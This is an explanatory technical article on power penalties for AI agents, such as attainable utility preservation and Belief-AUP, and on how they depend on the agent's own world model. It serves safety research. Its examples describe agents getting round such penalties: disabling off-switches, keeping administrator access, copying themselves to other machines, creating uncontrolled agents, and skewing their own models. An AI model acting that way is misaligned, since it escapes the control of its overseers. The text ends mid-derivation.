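# How power penalties depend on an AI agent's own world model and value estimates

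## How a power penalty is computed from an agent's own estimates

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. A power penalty is a term that designers subtract from the agent's score when an action changes its power. Power here means how well the agent could achieve a wide range of goals from its present situation, whether or not it pursues them. An agent with administrator access to a company network has more power than one without, even if it uses that access only to restart a printer. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) credits this definition to the computer scientist Alexander Turner and his colleagues. Their formal version takes the best total reward an agent could collect from a given state and averages it over many possible goals. It leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, since power should cover only what the agent can still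 bring about.

The idea of penalizing power grew out of work on side effects. If a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) also wanted agents to stay out of positions from which they could easily do damage. Their example was a cleaning robot that brings a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even though it doesn't plan to use the water there. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gave a reason to expect agents to end up in such positions unprompted. He proved that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and keeps it running.

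No sensor reads off an agent's power. The agent has to calculate it from what it has learned.

### States, rewards and Q-values

Most work on power penalties uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The transition function gives the probability of each possible new state, given the current state and the action. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. With γ = 0.996, the default in the first experiments on the penalty described below, it adds up to 250.

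A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the standard definition of a state's value under a policy, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. Turner and his colleagues use the term "attainable utility" for a state's value under the best possible policy for a given goal.

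Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a charging dock two steps away, and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Stepping towards the dock has a Q-value of 0.9, because the reward arrives one step later. The Q-values are 0.81 for standing still for one step and 0 for rolling down a staircase that the robot cannot climb.

### The AUP penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the penalty method that turns these differences into a charge. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, begin with an ordinary task reward *R* and add a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that serve only to measure the agent's abilities and never direct its work. For each auxiliary goal *i*, the agent compares the Q-value of the action it is considering with the Q-value of doing nothing, written ∅. The agent then optimises this reward in place of *R*:

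$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

If reaching the dock were the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for a step towards it, which is a small and recoverable change, would be 0.09 / 0.81, or about 0.11, times λ. The penalty for falling downstairs would be 0.81 / 0.81, or 1, times λ.

The denominator, which Turner and colleagues call the scale, corrects for the arbitrary size of rewards. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by a hundred does not change the best behaviour for those goals, but it makes the numerator a hundred times larger. The denominator grows by the same factor, so the fraction stays the same.

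The coefficient λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid changing its abilities. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's suspicion that the task reward is wrong. λ can easily be set too high. In Turner and colleagues' test worlds, the agent walks across a small grid to a goal square. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so every auxiliary Q-value falls to zero and the fraction that λ multiplies equals 1. Finishing a task worth 1 therefore gives a net reward of 1 − λ, and above λ = 1 the agent never finishes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, count the lack of a principled way to set λ and the need to compute the auxiliary Q-functions among the method's main limitations.

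The absolute value matters for power because it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides from people who want to switch it off raises its auxiliary Q-values, since a deactivated agent can achieve nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, and when Turner and colleagues tested one in a grid with an off-switch, the agent disabled the switch.

The 2019 experiments used randomly generated auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough to make the agent cautious in a grid where it could otherwise push a crate irretrievably into a corner. Turner's informal explanation is that an agent's abilities tend to increase or decrease together. A dead agent can do none of the things it might have wanted to do, for example, and a faster one can do most of them better. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative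 Side Effects*, write most proposals like AUP as the designer's reward minus λ times the distance between the state the agent has reached and a baseline state. The baseline is usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. AUP measures the distance in attainable utilities.

### Empowerment

An older measure of influence does without goals altogether. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and what its sensors register afterwards. In plainer words, it is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could carry into its own future by its choice of actions:

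$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later sensor state, and the maximum is taken over every probability distribution the agent might use to choose its actions. In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight such states has 3 bits, and one in a cell where every action leaves it in the same place has 0. Influence that the agent cannot observe adds nothing, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a newer version that scores the whole trajectory and lets each action depend on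 what has happened so far.

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment but found problems with the simplest version. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts for at most one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, though nothing of consequence has happened. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase today to remove the option of smashing it tomorrow. Turner and colleagues object that the measure depends too heavily on how the designer encodes the actions. Exact values take a lot of computation, so in practice researchers approximate them. AUP handles the button better, at least if some of the auxiliary goals depend on the electricity.

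### Where the numbers come from

The designer supplies the task reward, λ and the auxiliary goals, and the agent supplies every Q-value in the formula. An agent that knew the transition function exactly could calculate these values by planning, but *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning agents usually lack complete knowledge of the transitions and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that value functions "have to be estimated".

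The simplest way to estimate the Q-values is Q-learning. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to γ times the highest Q-value it has stored for the new state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. In the 2019 grids, which had a few dozen states each, the agent kept a table with an entry for every state and action and ran this update for all the auxiliary goals at once. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty converges to its true value with this method if the world is finite and the agent never stops exploring. Until then, the agent computes the penalty from the table's current estimates.

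In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of game worlds with billions of possible states, too many for a table. They replaced the table with a Q-network, a neural network that takes a view of the grid and returns estimated Q-values. They trained the network for a million steps on one auxiliary goal, then held it fixed while the agent learned its task. They also dropped the scale and took a plain average over the auxiliary goals. Their formula contains the optimal Q-function, and they call the learned one "a stand-in" for it.

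Some of the numbers also need a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from each action. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 250. Doing nothing has a Q-value of 249, because Q-values assume the best possible play afterwards, which for this goal means disabling the switch one step later. The difference is only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent runs forever or shuts down. To measure this larger effect, Turner and colleagues used a model to simulate several further steps of doing nothing after each option, then compared the Q-values at the end. Their agent without a model disabled the switch. The agent that simulated nine steps ahead did not, but its model was a perfect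 copy of the grid's rules, which no agent has outside a test world.

The Q-value of doing nothing is a prediction about what would happen if the agent did not act, so an agent that acts never finds out whether the prediction was right. Designers also have to choose which version of doing nothing to compare with, and that choice raises its own problems.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety research podcast AXRP, asked Turner why a penalty meant to protect people should rely on the agent's abilities. Filan argued that a broken vase is bad because its owner no longer has a vase, whatever the robot can or can't do with it. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the answer, since designers know which actions a robot has available, while a human's possible actions are hard to write down. He added that if people remain able to correct the robot, and the robot remains able to do the right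 thing, there is a limit to how far things can go wrong for them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes AUP for taking the agent's perspective and proposes a measure of human power instead, which also needs a model, but of how humans behave.

### A maintenance agent

In an invented example, a company's maintenance agent finds a faulty server and has three options. It can wait, repair the server with temporary administrator access and then return the access, or repair the server and keep the access, which would make the next repair quicker. The task reward is 0 for waiting, 1.0 for repairing the server and returning the access, and 1.4 for repairing it and keeping the access.

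There is one auxiliary goal, to keep control of the network. The company doesn't want the agent to pursue this goal, but uses it to measure how well the agent could achieve it. The true attainable utility for this goal is 10 after waiting, 10.5 after the repair (a working server is slightly more useful for any purpose) and 16 if the agent keeps its access. The scale is the value of waiting, 10, and λ is 1. The choice is a single decision with no later steps.

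| Action | Task reward | True attainable utility | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Repair and keep access | 1.4 | 16 | 6 / 10 = 0.60 | 0.80 |

Without the penalty, the agent would keep the access, since 1.4 is greater than 1.0. With the penalty at λ = 1, it repairs the server and gives the access back. It would do the same for any λ between about 0.73 and 20, so the designer has a wide range to choose from. Below that range the agent would keep the access, and above it the agent would wait instead of repairing the server.

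All of this arithmetic uses the true utilities, which the agent never has. It has value estimates, written $\hat{Q}$ to tell them from the true *Q*, and its actual score for keeping the access is

$$1.4 - \lambda\,\frac{|\hat{Q}(\text{keep access}) - \hat{Q}(\text{wait})|}{\hat{Q}(\text{wait})}$$

The estimator is whatever produces the hatted numbers, whether a Q-network, a world model or both. The agent hands the access back if the estimator returns values close to 16 and 10. With other values, the same formula and λ can favour a different action, and no term in the penalty would detect the error.

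Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this difficulty the world model problem. It is one of three problems they identify in building an agent that changes little in the world. The baseline problem is choosing the default world with which to compare an action. The impact measure problem is deciding which differences from that default matter, since every action rearranges countless atoms that nobody cares about. The world model problem is that the agent has to predict both the default and the difference with its own model of the world, which is always imperfect.

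Naiff and Goel identify two difficulties within the world model problem. As the agent learns and its model changes, its judgement of which actions have a low impact may drift away from people's. And since the agent measures impact with its own model, it has an incentive to alter the model until its actions look harmless, whatever they do in the real world. They describe the low-impact literature on both difficulties as "lacking". They discuss these questions in only a few paragraphs, although they rank them as highly as the other two problems.

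## Power as the agent believes it to be and power as it is

A power penalty can go wrong even when the agent calculates it perfectly, because the calculation depends on beliefs about the world. Designers could base it on the agent's own beliefs, on a fixed set of weaker beliefs that doesn't improve as the agent learns, or, in principle, on the world's true state and transition function.

Let $G_i$ be the total discounted reward for auxiliary goal *i*, and let *k* be the number of auxiliary goals. Write *b* for the agent's beliefs, *P* for the truth and *w* for the weaker beliefs. Then there are three candidates for the agent's power:

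$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{b}[G_i\mid\pi] \qquad \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{P}[G_i\mid\pi] \qquad \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{w}[G_i\mid\pi]$$

In a hypothetical case, an agent works next to a locked control cabinet, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for opening the cabinet. The keypad takes a four-digit code and allows one attempt. At first, the agent believes that the keypad works but doesn't know the code. Then a message that the agent had no reason to expect reveals the code. Later, staff replace the keypad with a key lock without telling anyone.

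| Moment | Agent's beliefs | True dynamics | Fixed weaker beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| After the message | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| After the lock change | 1 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Most people would say that the agent gained power when it learned the code and lost it when the lock changed. Power calculated from the agent's own beliefs shows only the gain, while power calculated from the true dynamics shows only the loss. The gain is missing under the true dynamics because the maximum is taken over every possible policy, including typing the right digits, so an agent that doesn't know the code already counts as able to open the cabinet. Under the weaker beliefs, measured power never changes.

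Another quantity gets all three moments right. Find the policy that looks best under the agent's beliefs, then work out how it would do in the actual world:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[G_i\mid\pi_i^b], \qquad \pi_i^b=\arg\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_b[G_i\mid\pi]$$

This gives 0.0001 at the start (if the agent guesses at random), then 1, then 0. It comes closest to what the agent can actually do. But nobody can calculate it from the agent's beliefs alone, because it also depends on facts those beliefs may be missing.

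The same ambiguity affects the power of the people around the agent. In *Reframing Impact*, a series of forum posts, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), explained an event's impact on a person as a change in that person's attainable utility. Under one of the posts, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, the commenter johnswentworth asked whether an agent should preserve the utility people expect to be able to get or the utility they can actually get. His example was people who believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. An agent that protects their expectations can deceive them about the ghosts, while an agent that protects their actual utility has no instructions, since there are no ghosts. Turner added the case of a driver who will soon realise that he is heading for a cliff. Realising this would lower his estimate of his prospects, so an agent protecting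 that estimate would distract him. Turner conceded that "the formalisms aren't quite right enough to use as an explicit objective". AUP avoids the human estimate by limiting the agent's own abilities, which leaves the question of whose beliefs about those abilities to use.

### Why a well-informed agent expects no gain

If designers define impact as a change in expected attainable utility from one moment to the next, an optimal agent with correct beliefs never expects any impact on its own goal. This is a drawback of using the agent's own beliefs to measure impact, though they are the obvious choice because they are the best information available.

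Let $V(s_t)$ be the attainable utility of the agent's own goal in the state at time *t*, and $r_t$ the reward at that time. If the agent acts optimally and its beliefs match the world, its attainable utility equals the next reward plus the discounted attainable utility that follows, on average:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}[\,r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})\,]$$

Now add up everything from the agent's starting point, with the rewards already collected plus the prospects that remain:

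$$M_t=\sum_{j<t}\gamma^j r_j+\gamma^t V(s_t)$$

One step later, the expected value of this total is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1}\mid s_t]=\sum_{j<t}\gamma^j r_j+\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[\,r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})\,]=M_t$$

The expected change is zero, and in a deterministic world the actual change is also zero at every step. If part of the state is hidden, the same argument holds with the agent's belief in place of the state.

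The robot that starts two steps from its charging dock has an attainable utility of 0.9. After one step its attainable utility is 1, which is no gain because 1 a step later is worth 0.9 at the start. Similarly, an agent that is going to take over a power station next week can already work out today that it is able to. By its own calculations, it had that power all along, so its power does not increase when it takes the station. The takeover surprises the people watching because they were wrong about what the agent could do.

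This result is easy to stretch too far. It covers the goal that the agent is pursuing, while power covers a wide range of goals. For an auxiliary goal *i* that the agent isn't pursuing, its actions may not be the best ones, so the equality becomes an inequality:

$$V_i(s_t)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\,r^i_t+\gamma V_i(s_{t+1})\,]$$

The total for that goal can fall, as when an agent with perfect beliefs destroys a bridge and loses power over everything on the far side, but such an agent cannot expect the total to rise. This measure therefore shows no expected gains in power for a well-informed agent, although a power penalty is mainly meant to catch gains.

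AUP's comparison with doing nothing can still be large for an agent with perfect beliefs. It was for the maintenance agent (16 against 10), which lost the chance to keep its access if it waited. If the chance stays open, though, most of the difference disappears. Suppose that waiting a step leaves the agent with the same attainable utility $V(s)$ as before. Then waiting is worth at least $\gamma V(s)$, provided rewards are never negative, and no action is worth more than $V(s)$, so

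$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)|\le(1-\gamma)V(s)$$

for any action at least as good as waiting. With γ = 0.996 and an attainable utility of 250, the most the agent can pay for is 1, which is the figure from the off-switch example. The agent pays for having its power one step early.

### Proxies and weaker beliefs

Designers can make a gain in power visible again by measuring a proxy, a quantity that usually changes when an agent takes power. Existing versions of AUP do this when they use a few fixed auxiliary goals, such as staying switched on. But a capable agent can increase its real ability without changing the proxy. If the auxiliary goal depends only on whether one particular process keeps running, an agent that launches copies of itself on other machines is not penalized for the copies.

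Using the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary goal narrows that gap, since the task is what the agent would want the power for. But the bound above then makes the penalty tiny. A designer can rescale it by dividing by $V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)$, the amount the agent loses by waiting. For the robot near its dock, the difference and the new divisor are both 0.09, so the fraction is 1 and the robot incurs the full penalty λ for a harmless step. It would incur the same penalty for seizing a data centre, if that were the best move for its task, so the penalty no longer distinguishes seizing power from doing the job well. It also no longer protects things irrelevant to the task, like the vase.

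The other solution is to calculate the penalty using beliefs that are deliberately less accurate than the agent's. A model that doesn't anticipate the agent's plans will show a jump in power when the agent carries them out. The nine-step simulation in Turner and colleagues' off-switch test worked roughly like this, because it falsely assumed that the agent would do nothing for the next nine steps.

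A fixed model ignores what the agent has learned. Suppose the maintenance agent has discovered that its temporary access also opens the backup servers, which the fixed model doesn't include. The fixed model might put the attainable utility of keeping the access at 10.5, no higher than after an ordinary repair, when the true figure is 16. The penalty for keeping access would then fall from 0.60 to 0.05, and the score would rise from 0.80 to 1.35, above the 0.95 for handing the access back. The more the agent learns that the fixed model lacks, the more power it can gain without being penalized. Evaluators outside the agent face the same trade-off.

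### Belief-AUP

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) contains the most developed penalty defined directly on an agent's beliefs. A corrigible agent lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi argues that no single reward can guarantee this in general, and instead gives the agent five separate objectives. The fourth is the penalty, called Belief-AUP.

The setting is a game between an assistant and a human. Part of the world's state, *S*, is hidden from both of them, and each gets a partial observation. The assistant can send a message, and then it either acts without permission (which disables the off-switch), waits for approval, or shuts itself down. If it waits, the human says yes or no. The assistant's posterior *b* gives its probability for each hidden state after its observation. Its updated posterior *b′* gives the probabilities after the action and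 the human's reply. The designer chooses *k* auxiliary utilities, each a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. Write $\bar u_i(b)$ for the value of auxiliary utility *i* that the assistant expects under the belief *b*. The penalty is the average change in these expected values:

$$\text{BeliefAUP}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\,\bar u_i(b)-\bar u_i(b')\,\big|$$

If the only auxiliary utility is whether the power supply works, and the assistant's confidence that it works drops from 90% before an action to 60% afterwards, the penalty is 0.3.

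Unlike ordinary AUP, the formula takes no maximum over policies, so an ability counts only if the designer builds it into an auxiliary utility, such as whether the off-switch works. It also uses the assistant's belief before the action as its baseline, because Nayebi assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. Since *b′* also takes in the human's reply, the assistant can be penalized for learning something as well as for changing something. If the reply reveals that the power supply was working all along, the assistant's confidence rises from 90% to 100%, and the penalty is 0.1 although the supply did not change. A well-calibrated agent expects its beliefs to move up as much as down, but the penalty uses an absolute value, so movements in both directions add to it.

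| Rank | Objective | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down |
| 2 | Switch access | minus the believed change in whether the off-switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | minus Belief-AUP |
| 5 | Task | a utility between −*B* and *B* |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5>0$. Nayebi also requires certain gaps between the weights. The one that matters most for the penalty is

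$$\alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ has to be the smallest nonzero value that the penalty can take. With this gap, even the smallest penalty outweighs the entire range of the task utility, from −*B* to *B*. A maintenance agent under these weights would never propose a repair that moved an auxiliary utility by any measurable amount. Ordinary AUP behaves the same way when λ is far too large.

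Nayebi's first theorem covers one round with exact objectives. In this setting, an optimal assistant always waits for approval, sends only true messages and has a penalty of zero. The proof relies mainly on deference. Once the assistant is sure to wait, the penalty only affects which true message it sends, and Nayebi assumes that a message with zero penalty exists.

As Nayebi writes it, the switch-access objective is zero whatever happens to the switch. An auxiliary utility equals 1 in a state if waiting there, followed by a human "off", leads to a shutdown state. But Nayebi defines the shutdown states to include every state that results from waiting and a human "off", so the utility is 1 everywhere. The theorem still holds because deference rules out disabling the switch anyway, and a designer could fix the definition by describing the shutdown states independently.

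### What the bound on failure assumes

A real agent would learn its objectives, and its planning would be imperfect. Nayebi's second theorem allows for both. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned weighted sum, over every possible history of the game, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one. A failure means that the assistant acts or shuts down without waiting, lies, or has a nonzero penalty. Then

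$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),\qquad C=\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}$$

$\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the safety margins that the weights leave for waiting, truthfulness and low impact, respectively. The low-impact margin is $\Delta_3=|c_{\min}|\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$.

This is a demanding requirement. Suppose *B* = 1, the smallest penalty is 0.1, and the weights are 60, 50, 40, 30 and 1, which satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions. The margins are then 8, 48 and 1, so *C* is about 1.15. If the assistant has learned each of the five objectives to within 0.01, which would be very good for a neural network, the errors can add up to 0.01 × 181 = 1.81 in the weighted sum. Even with perfect planning, the bound on the probability of failure is then about 8.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed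 1. Getting the bound down to 5% requires learning each objective to within about 0.00006. Better weights could raise this tolerance, but never above about 0.0003, because Nayebi's conditions force the first four weights to add up to more than 4.5α₄, while Δ₃ is less than 0.1α₄.

That error limit has to hold on every history. Nayebi's abstract describes objectives learned to a given mean-squared error, a much weaker condition because it averages over the data. Suppose the learned penalty is exact on 9,999 histories out of 10,000 and gives 0 instead of 1 on the last one. Its mean-squared error is 0.0001, but its largest error is 1. An optimising agent has a reason to prefer the history where the penalty is missing, so it won't visit histories at random. Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage and generalisation remain a problem, and they make up most of the original problem.

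The planning error also includes some model error. Nayebi measures $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ against the true objective, but a real planner has only the learned one. A planner that comes within η of the best score on the learned objective can fall short of the best score on the true one by as much as η + 2$\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$. So $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ can't be small unless the learned objective is already close to the true one on the histories that matter.

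The guarantee gets much weaker over several rounds. Nayebi's third theorem multiplies the bound by the sum of $\gamma^{-t}$ over all *T* rounds, which is 168,421 for γ = 0.05 and five rounds. A violation in a late round barely lowers the discounted score, so a nearly optimal planner could still commit one.

A γ close to 1 would keep the sum small, but the theorem also requires each margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 at best, and proposes clipping the rewards when γ is higher. The actual limit appears to be lower, because at γ = 1/3 the threshold equals $B_{\max}$, and the margin Δ₃ is always less than α₄, which is only one of the terms in $B_{\max}$. The required order of the weights implies a limit below 0.1, where a reward three steps away counts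 for less than a thousandth of its value. Turner and colleagues' first experiments used a γ of 0.996.

Nayebi also tracks human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that people have lost control. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever passes a level ℓ within T rounds is at most $e^{-\ell^2/2T}$. For a level of 0.9 over ten rounds, this bound is 96%, so it rules out very little.

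### When the penalty is zero and the power is real

All of these errors concern how well the assistant has learned its objectives, not whether its posterior is right. Belief-AUP uses the posterior in its definition, so a penalty calculated from a false belief counts as exactly correct.

Suppose the assistant proposes to shut off a circuit for maintenance, and the human approves. The circuit also powers the off-switch, but the assistant's posterior gives this wiring a probability of zero, and neither party mentions the switch. The auxiliary utility is 1 if the switch has power. The assistant expects this utility to be 1 both before and after the action, so the penalty is 0. The action actually disables the off-switch, and the utility drops from 1 to 0. There is no model error or planning error, and the theorem correctly gives a failure probability of zero, because Nayebi defines failure by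 the penalty that the assistant calculates.

A short calculation shows what a zero penalty does establish. Let *p* and *p′* be the true probabilities of the hidden states before and after the action. For any auxiliary utility between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{p}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{p'}[u]\big|\ \le\ \big|\mathbb{E}_{b}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u]\big|+d(b,p)+d(b',p')$$

where *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the penalty is zero, the real change can still be as large as the two distances together. In the wiring example both distances are 1, because the posterior rules out the true state, so the inequality allows any change at all. A theorem about real impact would need a limit on the posterior's error, and Nayebi's theorems don't have one.

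A correct posterior can also produce a misleading zero. Suppose the assistant flips a breaker without knowing its position, and rightly gives a probability of 0.5 to each position. It expects the power to be on with probability 0.5 both before and after the flip, so the penalty is 0, although the flip is certain to change something. The penalty is 0 because Belief-AUP takes the difference between two averages. A designer could instead average the absolute differences, with $\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}|u(S)-u(S')|$, where *S′* is the state that the action leads to from *S*. That gives 1 for the breaker. It wouldn't help with the wiring, since the assistant would still be averaging over states in which the switch keeps its power.

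Measuring human power instead of the agent's doesn't remove this dependence. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system, which they call the robot, should softly maximise how many goals people can reach. For each goal, the robot estimates the probability that a person would achieve it, raises that probability to a power, adds up the results over all the goals and takes the base-2 logarithm. A person who can choose freely between four certain outcomes has 2 bits of power. The robot avoids one source of error because it doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. But every probability comes from its world model, including its transition function and its assumptions about how rational people are and what they expect of each other. Heitzig and Potham distinguish the estimate they attribute to the person, who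 allows for the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out, from the robot's own estimate, which goes into the metric, but both come from the same model. If the robot believes that a building has four usable exits when two have jammed, it will calculate that the person inside has 2 bits of power when she has 1.

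## Abilities that the agent's world model leaves out

An agent's power penalty can be too low if its world model leaves out one of its abilities. Suppose the maintenance agent's world model leaves out the fact that administrator access opens a second network as well as the first. The true attainable utility of keeping the access is still 16, but 5 of that comes from the second network, so the agent estimates it at 11. The penalty falls from 0.60 to 0.10, and the score for keeping the access rises to 1.30. This is above the 0.95 for returning the access, so the agent keeps it.

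Latent power is power that an agent holds, or could easily gain, but that its estimator doesn't register. An agent that has never heard of the second network can't use its access to it, so it hasn't gained anything yet if power means what the agent's best plan would achieve in the actual world. But the agent will still have the access when it comes across the network a week later, and by then AUP's penalty for connecting is about 0. Doing nothing is now worth 16, because the agent already holds the access, and connecting is worth no more. Handing the access back would lower the attainable utility to 10.5, for a penalty of 5.5 / 16, or 0.34. So the penalty failed to stop the agent from keeping the access, and now it discourages the agent from giving it up.

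### Missing actions and untried ones

The simplest way for a world model to miss an ability is to leave out an action. Attainable utility is a maximum over policies, and the agent can only evaluate policies made of actions in its model. If the model is otherwise correct, leaving out an action can lower this maximum but can't raise it.

The penalty depends on a difference, though, so it matters where the missing action would be available. Let *m* be the utility that missing actions would add after each option. The true difference between keeping the access and waiting is then

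$$\big[\hat Q(\text{keep})+m(\text{keep})\big]-\big[\hat Q(\text{wait})+m(\text{wait})\big]$$

In the example, *m* is 5 for keeping the access and 0 for waiting, so the true difference is 6, not the estimated 1. If the agent could reach the second network either way, *m* would be 5 for both and the difference would be 1, as estimated. The dangerous omissions are abilities that only one option gives the agent, which are the abilities a power penalty is supposed to detect.

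Actions are easy to leave out when an agent is built on a language model. A company might describe such an agent's abilities by listing its tools, but a single tool for running commands covers every program the agent can write. The list also omits other agents' actions. Naiff and Goel point out that AUP measures what the agent itself can attain, so an agent could get around the penalty by creating a second agent that it doesn't control, or by convincing a person to act for it.

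A model can also contain an action without having learned what it does. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built test agents that learned a world of 20 states and 5 actions from 4,000 samples of random wandering. If an agent had never seen the result of an action in some state, its model gave all 20 states equal probability. If connecting to the second network always works but the maintenance agent has never tried it, a model built this way would give the connection a 5% chance of working and count only 0.25 of the second network's 5 points.

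Rare consequences are easy to miss even with a lot of data. If a login succeeds once in a thousand attempts, there is a 37% chance that a model's training data will include a thousand attempts and no success. With one attempt per step and γ = 0.996, retrying until the login succeeds is still worth about a fifth as much as a login that works immediately. An agent that had never seen a success and had concluded that the login always fails would value retrying at zero.

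### Facts the agent cannot observe

Sometimes the agent's model includes the right action and roughly what it does, but the result depends on something the agent can't see. For example, the administrator password might work on the second network only if an engineer reused it there, and the agent can't tell from its logs whether anyone did.

Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to password reuse. Its estimate for keeping the access is 11 + 5*p*, and its score is 1.3 − 0.5*p*. Returning the access scores 0.95, so the agent keeps the access whenever *p* is below 0.7. An agent that thinks it is 60% likely to gain control of a second network will therefore go ahead, and if its beliefs are well calibrated, it will gain control in 60% of such cases. Its penalty is 0.40 whether or not the password works. That is correct on average, but the accurate penalty would be 0.60 if the password works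 and 0.10 if it doesn't. A designer who worries mainly about the case where the password works would want a larger penalty.

Naiff and Goel think impact measures should be studied in a harder setting, where the agent sees only observations and predicts the next one from the earlier ones. The agent cannot distinguish two situations that have produced the same observations so far, even if it has far more power in one of them.

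### What the policy knows and the estimator doesn't

In the cases so far, the agent itself lacks the knowledge. But many agents choose actions with one part of the system and compute the penalty with another, so the penalty can miss abilities the policy has learned. In Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments, for example, the Q-network used to compute the penalty was frozen, so it didn't reflect anything the policy learned afterwards.

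*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a policy must have learned an accurate model of its environment, not just habits, if it is good at enough different goals. A tester can recover that model from the policy's choices.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the server room, then restart the server", and either-or combinations of these sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Nothing else about the agent matters, including its architecture and training.

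The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a certain login works, according to the agent. She offers it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by having at most 30 out of 100 attempts succeed or by having more than 30 succeed. A competent agent will go for whichever is more likely, and its first action shows which one it chose. The tester repeats this with 31, 32 and so on, and the point at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the probability. If *P* is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate, then

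$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

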